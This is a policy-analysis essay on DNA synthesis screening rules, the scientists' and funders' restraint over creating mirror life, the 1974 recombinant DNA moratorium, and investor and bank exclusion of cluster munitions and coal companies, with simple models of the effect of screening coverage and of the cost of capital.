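Estimates of the consortium's market share have hardly changed. The biotechnology publication GEN reported that the five founders made 80% of all synthesised genes. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* reports that in 2017 the consortium estimated its members' share of global capacity at 80%. Jaime Yassif, a biosecurity specialist at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), infers that about one in five orders probably goes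 unscreened.

That inference is rough, because some companies outside the consortium also screen, and the estimate is old and comes from the consortium. Consortium members also make up a much smaller share of companies than of sales. Forty members would be only a fifth of the roughly 200 companies that IFP counts. Sentinel's 2030 target is for more than 80% of companies to screen, so the industry could be far from meeting it even if consortium members still make 80% of the genes.

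Several studies, most of them unpublished, suggest that providers screen inconsistently, although researchers have disputed the methods of one published in 2025.

### The cost of refusing alone

A company that skips screening can fill orders faster and charge less. Rogue Scholar's *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (2026), which summarises a paper by Jacob Beal and Tessa Alexanian, calls this a collective action problem. Companies that screen would all be better off if everyone did, but they lose business to competitors that don't. Gammack expects that some company will eventually choose certain revenue over voluntary guidance.

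Many of Khan's suppliers treated such competition as an excuse to sell, but leading DNA companies have asked governments to make screening compulsory. In June 2026, GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) publicly called on Congress to mandate screening and record-keeping. Leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed it, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), a note from one of the organisers. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also signed, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*.

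Nvidia and ASML, by contrast, have lobbied for looser restrictions. The difference probably has more to do with money than with conscience. Export controls reduce chip suppliers' sales to some of their largest customers, while a screening rule would lose DNA companies few orders and make competitors that don't screen now pay for it too.

Established companies might also welcome a rule that small rivals can't afford to follow. Hopkins's *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, as a danger for screening policy. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) argues that uniform standards would help prevent it. Free screening software and cheaper customer checks would also make it harder for large companies to use compliance costs against small ones.

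### American rules

The US health department first issued voluntary screening guidance for DNA companies in 2010 and later updated it, according to ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*. In April 2024 the White House science office issued a framework, described in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, that tied screening to federal funding. Scientists with federal money for life sciences research could buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed the screening requirements, but suppliers only had to declare that they did.

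On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered the government to revise or replace this framework. The replacement came 15 months after his deadline, and during those months suppliers were unsure what it would require. From 13 October 2026, an existing standard was due to require suppliers to judge sequences by what they do as well as by their resemblance to listed ones. Eleven days before that date, Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not issued the guidance it had promised on how to do this.

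The White House published its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November 2026. Federally funded life scientists will have to buy from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen orders with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also test suppliers, so certification will no longer depend on a company's own claims. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

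NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that the penalties fall on buyers. Scientists who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. Universities therefore have a strong reason to control purchasing, but a supplier whose customers are all privately funded has much less reason to screen, because the policy doesn't cover those customers.

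The policy may also not last, since a future administration can revise it without Congress, and NIST's work depends on available funding. Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but was unsure that NIST would get the money, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of Science's reporting.

Congress could close the gap by passing a law that covers every supplier. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a group that campaigns for such a law, traces the idea to the earlier Securing Gene Synthesis Act. In January 2026 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to require DNA companies to screen orders and customers. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* says the bill would also create a place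 at NIST to test biosecurity tools, so that the rules could keep up with the technology.

House members have introduced their own bill, and both bills have bipartisan support. Neither was law when NTI reviewed them on 12 November 2026. NTI wants the sponsors to combine the bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. California is considering its own screening bill, AB 1864, but Gammack thinks separate state rules would be hard to administer.

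### Britain, the European Union and China

Britain still relies on the government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, which addresses everyone who buys or sells synthetic DNA in the country. In August 2026 ministers were considering legislation to require screening, according to unnamed people cited in The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). One option was to amend existing law to make suppliers check that customers were legitimate.

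The European Commission has proposed compulsory screening as part of a European Biotech Act. The Commission says that differing or missing national rules make compliance more expensive and put some competitors at a disadvantage. The Act is also meant to simplify regulation and help biotechnology companies raise money (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). White & Case's *EU Biotech Act* explains that the screening and reporting duties would apply to certain high-risk products and to machines that make DNA.

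In June 2026 the regulation containing the screening rules was still awaiting translation before Parliament and the Council could begin formal scrutiny, according to Arthur Cox's *Bridging the Gap*. The Council had agreed a position only on a companion directive, which covers other matters.

American and European rules would not cover China, which has the most DNA companies. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* recommends that the American and Chinese governments discuss screening in their talks on AI. Screening would burden AI developers very little, and neither government has a strong reason to oppose it. Several leading Chinese suppliers already take steps to prevent misuse.

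National rules can also influence suppliers abroad. IFP spoke to a German company that had adopted a better screening tool because its customers needed to qualify for American research grants. The US government achieved this by attaching a condition to its own spending, without anything like the foreign direct product rule. The method works on companies that want American-funded customers but has little effect on others.

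### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

A benchtop synthesizer is a small machine that makes DNA in the laboratory, so its owner no longer has to order each sequence from a DNA company. Screening that a few hundred companies once did would therefore have to happen at every machine, or each machine would need a connection to someone who could screen its sequences. Few laboratories have these machines so far, but IFP expects them to become more common and to produce longer sequences.

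The proposed answer is to make the machines' manufacturers responsible. Under the 2024 American framework, they had to check that buyers were legitimate and keep track of machines that changed hands, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. They also had to restrict sales of the special chemicals the machines need. This last requirement gives a manufacturer some control after the sale, much as ASML keeps some control over machines in Chinese factories by maintaining them.

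The November 2026 policy also bars new machines from making any sequence until verified screening software has authorised it, except during limited offline use under NIST-approved conditions. The rule resembles PauseAI's proposal for licensing firmware on AI chips, but DNA machines are easier to control because there are still few of them. IFP argues that building in controls now will be far easier than adding them to thousands of machines later.

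However, the new rule doesn't apply to machines already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer to exchange or buy back old machines, but doesn't require it. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, told Science that she worries about these older machines. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (November 2026) wrote in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that, as far as they could tell, nobody in the world was working full-time on securing benchtop machines.

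### Whether screening would stop a determined attacker

Sceptics say one careless supplier is enough to defeat the system. As ChinaTalk puts it, screening could work 99.9% of the time and still fail disastrously. Sentinel's staff reply that, besides blocking orders, screening discourages some people from placing them at all and can alert the police to those who do.

A simplified version of their argument shows how much the reports matter. Suppose that an attacker chooses suppliers at random and keeps trying until he succeeds or the police stop him. Let *q* be the chance that a supplier catches an order, which is the share of companies that screen multiplied by the share of dangerous orders they detect. Let *r* be the chance that a caught order leads to the attacker being stopped for good. The chance that he eventually gets the DNA is

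P(success) = (1 − q) / (1 − q(1 − r))

If screening companies detect 90% of dangerous orders and half of the detected orders lead to an arrest, the results are:

| Companies that screen | Attacker eventually succeeds |
|---|---|
| 10% | 95% |
| 20% | 90% |
| 50% | 71% |
| 80% | 44% |
| 100% | 18% |

The first few companies to screen achieve very little, which supports the case for requiring screening by law rather than waiting for it to spread voluntarily. If *r* is zero, the attacker always succeeds eventually unless companies catch every dangerous order, so a company that refuses an order without reporting it may only delay him. IFP's fuller model, built with the biotechnologist Rocco Casagrande, also allows for people who give up before ordering. In that model too, screening has little benefit at low coverage, but the benefit rises rapidly once coverage passes 50 or 60%.

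In the model, coverage also helps much less if attackers can tell which companies don't screen. IFP therefore wants to keep them uncertain, and compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter for tracking stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities that introduced LoJack, although fewer than 2% of cars had it. The comparison is imperfect, because someone planning mass murder may accept risks that a car thief would not. Certification may also make it easier to tell which companies don't screen, since scientists have to know which suppliers they are allowed to use.

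Whether screening is worth its cost depends heavily on how likely an attack is. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe estimated that mandatory screening in Britain would return £3.50 for every £1 spent, a net benefit of £150 million a year over 20 years, which implies annual costs of about £60 million and benefits of about £210 million. The benefits are very uncertain because they come from avoiding pandemics of a kind that has never happened, but they would have to be overestimated by a factor of more than 3.5 before screening lost money. A minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026) shows that British officials invited the Centre to present the study.

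Advocates expect AI to make an attack more likely by giving more people the necessary skills, but the evidence so far is mixed. Sentinel co-funded a trial of 153 people with no biology training. Language models from mid-2025 did not substantially help participants complete a full set of laboratory tasks, though those who used them did better on 16 of the 17 individual tasks. Models have improved since.

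Even supporters of the new American policy want more than it requires. Kevin Esvelt of MIT told Science that it would make DNA harder to misuse, but he found some of its key terms vague and hoped that suppliers would screen all their customers, including those the policy doesn't cover. Gronvall considers screening necessary but "one of many tools", and would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural pandemics. IFP largely agrees, and sees screening as a way to gain time while such defences develop.

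Sentinel's staff also admit that technical advances could make screening less reliable than they had hoped, and say they would then give it a lower priority. They have already started a second programme to secure other suppliers, beginning with contract research organisations and automated laboratories.

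## Mirror life: researchers and funders who declined to proceed

Many of the scientists best placed to build a dangerous mirror organism have agreed not to try, and some research funders support them. DNA companies, by contrast, refuse only individual orders.

Many molecules in living things are chiral, meaning they can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life overwhelmingly uses one form of each, building DNA and RNA from right-handed units and proteins from left-handed amino acids. A mirror organism would reverse all of these. None exists, and none could evolve from ordinary life, because evolution works in small steps and could not reverse every molecule at once.

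Individual mirror molecules exist, and because the body breaks them down slowly, they can make longer-lasting drugs. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* counts more than 20 approved medicines that contain at least one right-handed amino acid. Individual mirror molecules can't reproduce, and the World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) does not regard them as a focus of concern.

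Unlike a mirror drug, a mirror bacterium could reproduce, and the properties that make mirror drugs last would help it survive. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules, so they might miss a mirror bacterium. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Katarzyna Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, compared molecules to hands in gloves, saying that her left glove won't fit her right hand. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect a mirror bacterium, and most antibiotics would probably fail against it.

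### The warning of December 2024

Scientists had seen the danger much earlier. *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, quotes a 1992 warning that mirror organisms "would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life". But nobody examined the risk thoroughly until 38 scientists did so in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), a Science article with a 299-page technical report.

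The signatories included two Nobel laureates, Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter, and 16 members of national academies. They worked in fields from immunology to ecology, in countries including the United States, China, India and Brazil. Some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. In *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, McCarty and Moorhouse describe how Adamala and another signatory, the biochemist Michael Kay, changed their minds, and mention a 2019 US National Science Foundation grant for work on mirror cells.

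Most of the group were sceptical about the danger at first, but they ended up unable to rule out that a mirror bacterium could spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They also concluded that safeguards wouldn't solve the problem. Scientists could make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient found only in the laboratory, but somebody else could then remove that dependence fairly easily.

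The article asked for several things:

- Nobody should be permitted to do research that aims to create mirror bacteria.
- Funders should say publicly that they won't support such research.
- Governments and others should prevent the production of a complete mirror genome, or of a set of mirror proteins sufficient to build a cell.
- Governments should consider monitoring purchases of certain mirror components, and passing further laws.

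It proposed no new restrictions on useful mirror molecules and supported continuing most research on synthetic cells of ordinary handedness. Its recommendation against creating mirror life would lapse if compelling evidence emerged that such organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous, so anyone who wanted to build one would first have to show that it was safe.

Adamala and colleagues judged the capability to be "at least a decade away". *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives a range of 10 to 50 years, depending on how many of the steps turn out to be hard, and The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* reports an estimate of 10 to 30 years and about $500 million. The cell biologist Stuart Newman told GMWatch, which campaigns against genetic engineering, that he expected mirror organisms in about five years. These are all informed guesses, since nobody has yet built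 even an ordinary bacterium entirely from non-living parts.

### From a warning to a funding ban

The researchers appear to have stopped, although neither of the two accounts reporting this would include a secret project. Two of the signatories wrote in Think Global Health in 2025 that, to the best of their team's knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had halted, and that they knew of no scientist who still had this as a long-term goal. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, July 2026) likewise reported no known group working on it, although the EU, the United States and China had all funded such projects, some as recently as 2019.

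In February 2025, after a meeting at Asilomar in California, nearly 100 more researchers, funders and policymakers joined the signatories in a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. A new non-profit, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, helped arrange further conferences. The first was at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025, and another was in Singapore on 28 and 29 September 2026. The US National Academies had meanwhile begun their own investigation. Academy members who signed the Science article did so as individuals, so their signatures don't commit the academies.

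International bodies mostly supported the signatories. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the Secretary-General, published a brief in March 2026 calling for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible. According to a United Nations University summary, the brief proposes a global forum to agree on red lines. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and called for a precautionary global moratorium, according to The Straits Times, though none of these bodies can prohibit laboratory work.

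The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways. A footnote includes the creation of mirror organisms in this definition. The ban covers research that is intended to produce such a result or has a substantial risk of doing so. If a project could produce such a result, an independent panel must review it before an agency can fund it. Violators face the same loss of funding as under the later policy on DNA screening.

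The policy also covers some privately funded work. A university that receives federal life-sciences money must look for dangerous research on its premises that other funders are paying for, and report it every year. A company or institute that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent oversight, though not doing so may make it harder to get federal funding later. According to the policy, stopping everyone in the United States would require further legislation. There is also no global prohibition.

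### How dangerous a mirror bacterium would be

Critics of the warning have disputed both the danger and the scientists' motives. A commenter on LessWrong's *Biological risk from the mirror world* did not find it scary at all. He pointed out that nature already contains some mirror amino acids and that many organisms can process them. He thought a mirror bacterium would reproduce much more slowly than its ordinary competitors and lose out to them, and that the body's defences that don't depend on handedness would kill it. Other critics, quoted by GMWatch, suspected the scientists of choosing a safely distant danger to look responsible. One called the statement "virtue signalling", and another said it let the scientists avoid the question of how to regulate risky virus research now.

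The reply to the commenter was that the body could make antibodies against mirror molecules but might never get the signal to do so. Experiments show that cells have trouble cutting mirror proteins into the pieces that normally trigger an antibody response. The argument about competition is harder to answer. Adamala and colleagues accept that a mirror bacterium would be worse at obtaining some nutrients, but think freedom from predators might more than make up for this disadvantage in some environments.

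A British government roundtable in January 2025 was less certain than the Science article. *Mirror life* (2025), the Government Office for Science's notes of the meeting, points out that reversed molecules might also stop a bacterium from causing disease in some of the usual ways, such as by invading cells. The participants didn't know how far this would offset its ability to evade the immune system. They also thought some existing antibiotics could treat an infected patient, although nobody could treat an entire ecosystem with them. The roundtable wasn't a fully independent check, since Winter and another signatory, Patrick Yizhi Cai, took part.

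The roundtable concluded that many of the risks would remain unknown unless somebody created mirror life. This makes the scientists' condition hard to satisfy, because the most direct way to test whether a mirror bacterium is safe is to create one, which they want to prevent. Researchers can reduce some of the uncertainty without creating one by studying how immune systems respond to individual mirror molecules, as Adamala and colleagues suggest. If immune systems responded strongly, the case for the ban would be much weaker.

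### Where to draw the line

Almost everyone in the debate distinguishes between mirror molecules and mirror organisms that can reproduce. They agree much less about the steps in between, because the same advances can lead to better drugs and bring a mirror cell closer.

Adamala and colleagues would draw the line late, at a complete mirror genome or set of proteins. According to WHO, some scientists would draw it much earlier, at the mirror ribosome. Cells make proteins in ribosomes, so a mirror version could be valuable to drug developers. The British roundtable discussed a third option, limiting the length of mirror DNA. This would allow drugs that use short strands but could interfere with efforts to store data in long ones, which interest researchers because mirror DNA is so durable. The American policy names mirror organisms but no intermediate steps, so reviewers will have to decide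 case by case when a project comes too close to creating one.

The earlier a line is drawn, the more useful research it rules out, but a late line leaves less work for anybody who decides to cross it. The roundtable warned that banning all mirror research could end beneficial work on medicines and materials, and would leave Britain less able to manage the risks. The Straits Times article, written from the National University of Singapore, which co-hosted the September meeting, proposes increasing scrutiny as a project combines more of the necessary capabilities, instead of drawing a single line. This is sensible, but somebody has to notice that a project is combining them. At the end of 2025 the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund warned that research with other aims could inadvertently make mirror life easier to create.

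### Funders, specialists and suppliers

The proposals rely on three kinds of governance node. Funders are the easiest to identify. Grant applicants have to explain what they intend to do, so funders, unlike most equipment suppliers, learn a project's purpose before it starts. If a mirror cell really would cost half a billion dollars, the large public agencies could make it much harder to build by refusing together. But one willing funder would be enough, and many governments and some wealthy individuals could afford that much.

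The specialists may be harder to replace. Few people have the skills to build complex mirror molecules or synthetic cells, and many of the leading ones signed the Science article or the later statement. A determined funder would have to recruit from those who hadn't signed or train new people, and either could take years. Better AI might shorten that time. The Straits Times cites a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, arguing that a sufficiently powerful AI model could considerably reduce the time needed to create a mirror bacterium.

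The last group is suppliers of specialised mirror components. Adamala and colleagues want governments to consider monitoring these purchases, which would extend the idea behind DNA order screening to a much smaller market. According to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, The Economist has called for similar controls on orders, an agreement among countries not to fund mirror organisms, and limits on AI systems that could help create them. Drug researchers also buy mirror components, so a supplier would have to check the customer's purpose as well as the product.

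### The recombinant DNA moratorium

The organisers of the 2025 meeting chose Asilomar because biologists had met there fifty years earlier to end a pause of their own. In the early 1970s researchers learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that an altered gut bacterium might escape and spread cancer or resistance to antibiotics. In July 1974 eleven American scientists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford, published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or put DNA from animal viruses into them. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed a basic method of the field, were among the eleven.

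The pause lasted about seven months, and no laboratory is known to have broken it. Researchers had several reasons to comply. The scientists who asked for it were leaders of the field and were giving up experiments of their own. The request covered only part of the work and promised a conference to decide what should happen next, so nobody had to abandon a career. Most of the scientists depended on public grants, and anyone who went ahead risked stricter rules for all of them. Berg later argued that scientists must reach such agreements before company scientists dominate a field.

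In February 1975 around 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar and replaced the pause with rules. Researchers could resume most experiments if they took precautions that matched the estimated risk, such as using weakened bacteria that would not survive outside a laboratory. The attendees agreed to keep deferring the most dangerous experiments. ORF Middle East credits the conference with influencing the rules of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the biosafety levels that laboratories use worldwide. NIH issued its guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as the feared accidents did not happen.

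Those guidelines applied only to institutions with NIH money, and companies followed them voluntarily. NIH's control over grants still gave the rules some force. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without the required approvals, and NIH took away some of his funding.

Critics say the organisers made their task easier by leaving out the hardest subjects. They set aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings, and treated the matter as a question of laboratory safety, on which they were the experts. The public had almost no part in the decision. Leaving out weapons looks worst in retrospect, because the Soviet Union was then secretly building a large biological weapons programme that went on to use genetic engineering. The mirror-life campaign has been broader. Its founding article discusses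 deliberate misuse, and the organisers of the Paris conference invited lawyers, ethicists and social scientists.

Researchers who declined to create mirror life also gave up less than those who observed the 1974 moratorium. The experiments paused in 1974 were cheap, the methods worked, and many laboratories were eager to begin. The moratorium is therefore good evidence that scientists will hold back, at least for seven months, from something they can do and want to do. The refusal to create mirror life has already lasted longer, but nobody could have created it in that time.

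### Refusal or difficulty

The refusal may not have delayed anything yet, as a hypothetical timetable shows. Suppose a mirror cell needs 20 years of progress in mirror molecules and ordinary synthetic cells, which will continue in any case, and five years of work that only a mirror-cell project would do, which can overlap with the last five years of the other research. If nobody refuses, the cell arrives in year 20. If everyone refuses for ten years and then gives in, it can still arrive in year 20. If they refuse until year 18, it arrives in year 23, three years late. On these assumptions, a refusal delays the cell only if it lasts beyond year 15.

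The Science article exempts most related research, which would therefore continue. Bostrom argues that people reach neglected capabilities indirectly as the rest of science advances, and that argument applies strongly here. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell, nicknamed SpudCell, that could copy its own genome, grow and divide for a few generations. Its molecules have ordinary handedness and it isn't alive in the usual sense, but work like this will make a mirror cell easier to build, even if the researchers don't intend that.

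The lack of profit also makes it easier to refuse. Mirror bacteria could in principle manufacture mirror drugs in quantity, which the British roundtable called a key motivation for developing them, so NTI's *Risky Business* goes slightly too far in saying that mirror life offers no practical benefit. But Adamala and colleagues and WHO say chemists could make enough of these molecules without bacteria. No company has much reason to proceed if they are right, but one might if chemical methods stay too expensive for a valuable drug.

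Difficulty and lack of profit don't fully explain why researchers and funders declined to proceed. Ordinary synthetic cells are also very hard to make and have earned little money, yet many laboratories work on them. Governments had also funded mirror-cell projects, and several signatories had wanted to build a mirror cell. This suggests that without the warning some scientists would still be trying. But the most recent grants that Ireland mentions date from 2019, five years before the warning. If no funder made another grant between then and the warning, interest may already have been fading.

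Better records could help settle this. They could show whether a laboratory that ended a project in 2024 or 2025 had run out of grant money or had stopped while the work was funded and going well, which would be evidence of refusal. Funders could also disclose whether they had rejected any proposals because of the risk. Without such records, future historians will face the problem Maas described in his collection of unbuilt technologies, where people assume in hindsight that an abandoned project would never have worked.

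The mirror ribosome may test researchers' restraint sooner than the mirror cell does. It would be useful to drug developers, but some scientists already want to forbid it. Researchers who could build one and chose not to would be giving up something valuable, as the biologists of 1974 did.

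## Cluster munitions and nuclear weapons: investors who exclude producers

Research funders can refuse to pay for a mirror cell before anyone builds one. Investors who object to a weapon usually get involved later, when a company already makes it profitably and has plenty of shareholders who don't object.

Investors and banks can put pressure on a company that makes these weapons. If enough investors sell its shares, the price falls. This raises the company's cost of capital, the return it must offer investors, and some of its projects may no longer be worth funding. Banks can refuse to lend to the company or to find buyers for its bonds. Investors who keep their shares can vote for new directors or press the managers to drop the product. Public exclusion can also stigmatise a weapon, so that politicians and customers avoid it even if the company's finances are sound.

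Selling a company's shares usually withholds no money from it, because the buyer pays the investor who sold them. The company needs investors to agree to provide money only when it borrows or issues new shares.

### The cluster munitions ban

Cluster munitions scatter bomblets over a wide area, and those that fail to explode can kill civilians years later. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer these weapons, or to help anyone else do so. More than a hundred states have joined, but the United States, Russia and China have not.

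Members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions disagree about whether investing in a producer counts as helping it. Belgium restricted such investment in 2007, before the convention existed, and Ireland, Luxembourg, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Italy later passed their own restrictions. These laws have gaps. The Dutch one lets a fund that tracks a stock-market index hold a producer that makes up less than 5% of the index. Swiss law forbids direct financing, but forbids indirect financing only if the investor is using it to get around the ban.

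Some large investors excluded producers without a law requiring it. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which invests the country's oil and gas revenue, adopted ethical guidelines in 2004 and excluded several makers of cluster munitions in 2005. The Dutch pension fund ABP did the same in 2007, after a television documentary showed savers what their pensions were financing. In early 2009 Norway also excluded Textron, an American company best known for Cessna aircraft and Bell helicopters.

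### Why Textron stopped

On 30 August 2016, Textron announced that it would stop making the CBU-105, a cluster bomb it called the Sensor Fuzed Weapon. According to Abramson and Jensen's *Textron to Halt Cluster Bomb Production*, the CBU-105 was the last cluster munition manufactured in the United States. Textron reported its final delivery in 2017.

Textron (2016) said in its regulatory filing that it was ending production "in light of reduced orders". In a longer excerpt quoted by Inside Defense, the company explained that sales had relied on foreign customers and needed approval from the US government and Congress, which the "current political environment" had made difficult to obtain. Textron did not concede that the weapon was wrong, and its spokesman told AFP that the bomb was smart and reliable (ARY News, *Last US cluster-bomb maker to stop production*, 2016).

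The evidence supports both of these reasons, which concern customers. In 2013 Textron won a $641 million contract to supply 1,300 of the bombs to Saudi Arabia. Human Rights Watch's *Statement during Open Society Foundations event* (2016) reports that the Saudi-led coalition then repeatedly used cluster munitions in civilian areas of Yemen, and that some CBU-105s failed to meet the required 1% reliability standard. In May 2016 the US government blocked a transfer to Saudi Arabia, which the Las Vegas Review-Journal described as Washington's first concrete sign of unease about the bombing. A month later the House of Representatives came within 12 votes of banning such transfers.

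Norway, by contrast, had excluded Textron for more than seven years while production continued. If losing investors had been enough to end production, Textron would probably have stopped much sooner. Instead, it stopped within months of losing access to a major customer.

Investors may still have contributed through stigma. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, had for years published lists of companies that made cluster munitions and urged banks and funds to drop them. The campaign may have helped create the political environment that Textron complained about. But the deaths in Yemen would have caused an outcry anyway, and a reporter in Providence, Textron's home city, drew local activists to the issue by writing about the bombs.

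The weapon was also easy to give up. Defense Daily's *Textron to Take Restructuring Charge, Stop Production of Sensor Fuzed Weapon* puts the cost of the whole restructuring, which included other cuts, at $110 million to $140 million. Textron's revenue that year was almost $14 billion. Exclusion can be a strong incentive in such a case because investors shun the entire company over a product that earns little of its income. Once orders had dried up, Textron had almost no reason to keep making a weapon that put those investors off.

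After American production ended, other countries went on making cluster munitions. The United States kept its stockpile and began sending cluster shells to Ukraine in 2023.

### How much exclusion raises the cost of capital

The finance professors Berk and van Binsbergen (2023), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, calculated how much exclusion should matter to a company's finances. They compared a market in which all investors are alike with one in which some refuse to hold "dirty" shares. In the second market everyone else has to hold more dirty shares, and will do so only at a lower price, which means a higher expected return. The resulting increase in the cost of capital, relative to that of clean companies, is approximately

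Increase = MRP × V_D × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²)

- MRP is the market risk premium, the extra yearly return that investors expect from shares compared with a safe asset. Berk and van Binsbergen use 6%.
- V_D is the dirty companies' share of total market value. The more of the market they make up, the more the remaining investors have to absorb.
- γ is the fraction of wealth that belongs to investors who exclude. Dividing it by 1 − γ shows how much excluded wealth there is for each dollar held by everyone else.
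- ρ is the correlation between the returns of clean and dirty shares. If they always moved together, ρ would be 1 and the last term would be zero, because investors could swap one for the other without taking on any new risk.

For the American market, Berk and van Binsbergen classed companies left out of an ethical index, the FTSE4Good, as dirty. These made up 27% of market value, and their correlation with the clean companies was 0.93. About 2% of the money in mutual funds was in funds that excluded on ethical grounds. The calculation is then

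6% × 0.27 × (0.02/0.98) × (1 − 0.93²) ≈ 0.0045%

A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so the increase is a little under half a basis point. (Berk and van Binsbergen report 0.44.) A company raising $1 billion would pay about $44,000 more a year, which would hardly ever make it cancel a project. The result stays small under their other assumptions:

| Wealth that excludes | Dirty share of market | Correlation | Increase in cost of capital |
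|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 27% | 0.93 | 0.44 basis points |
| 2% | 18% | 0.80 | 0.79 basis points |
| 33% | 27% | 0.93 | 10.6 basis points |

In a later summary, Berk and van Binsbergen say that socially responsible investors would need to make up more than 80% of the market to have a significant effect. At 80%, the approximation gives an increase of about 0.88 percentage points.

Weapons makers are a much smaller group than the dirty companies in this example, so other investors can absorb their shares more easily, but those shares also move less closely with the rest of the market. Suppose that weapons makers make up 2% of the market, that a tenth of investors exclude them and that their shares have a correlation of 0.6 with the rest of the market. The full formula also multiplies by the variance of the excluded shares relative to the market's, which Berk and van Binsbergen could ignore because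 the two were about equal. If the variance is twice the market's for weapons makers, their cost of capital still rises by only 1.7 basis points.

Berk and van Binsbergen tested whether exclusion affects share prices, using changes in FTSE4Good index membership from 2002 to 2021. If it does, a company's share price should rise when it joins the index and fall when it leaves. Prices rose by 0.24% when companies joined, too little to distinguish from chance.

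This is weaker evidence than it may appear. The largest fund that followed the index held about $12 billion in 2021, in a market worth $50 trillion, so a large effect was unlikely. The test supports the claim that exclusion does little at its present scale. Predictions of what would happen if a third of investors refused to hold the shares depend on the model, which assumes that other investors can easily buy them. *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* (Green and Vallee, 2024) notes that economists still disagree about whether exclusion affects share prices at all.

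### Banks that stopped lending to coal companies

Green and Vallee studied lenders instead of shareholders. An investor can look up a share price and buy in seconds, but a new bank has to investigate a company before making it a large loan, while the company's existing bank already knows it well. A company may therefore find it much harder to replace a bank than a shareholder.

Between 2014 and 2021, 82 banks announced policies that restricted their financing of coal. Green and Vallee scored each policy from zero to one by how many kinds of coal deal it ruled out. Barclays scored 0.93 at its strictest, while the Japanese bank MUFG, which mainly refused to finance new coal power plants, scored 0.14. Green and Vallee then matched the policies to nearly 20,000 loans and bonds of 486 coal companies.

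Banks might have left companies because those companies were shrinking and no longer wanted to borrow. To account for this, Green and Vallee measured each company's exposure to the policies by which banks it had used between 2009 and 2013, before the policies existed. A company that had used Barclays, for example, was more exposed than one that had used MUFG. They compared companies of similar size in the same country and year. They also checked that when a company borrowed from several banks, those with strict policies cut lending more than the others, which a fall in the company's own demand would not explain.

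Companies whose exposure was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between companies) issued 20% less debt a year. After 2015, coal plants whose owners were more exposed by the same amount were 41% more likely to close in a given year. Green and Vallee found no detectable shift to banks without policies, and the companies did not replace the lost debt by issuing shares. Small companies and mining companies lost the most financing.

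The 2024 working paper version of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* estimated that these policies had cut emissions by one gigaton of carbon dioxide equivalent, but the published version lowered this to 0.62 gigatons. The working paper also warned that its estimate ignored emissions from whatever replaced the closed plants.

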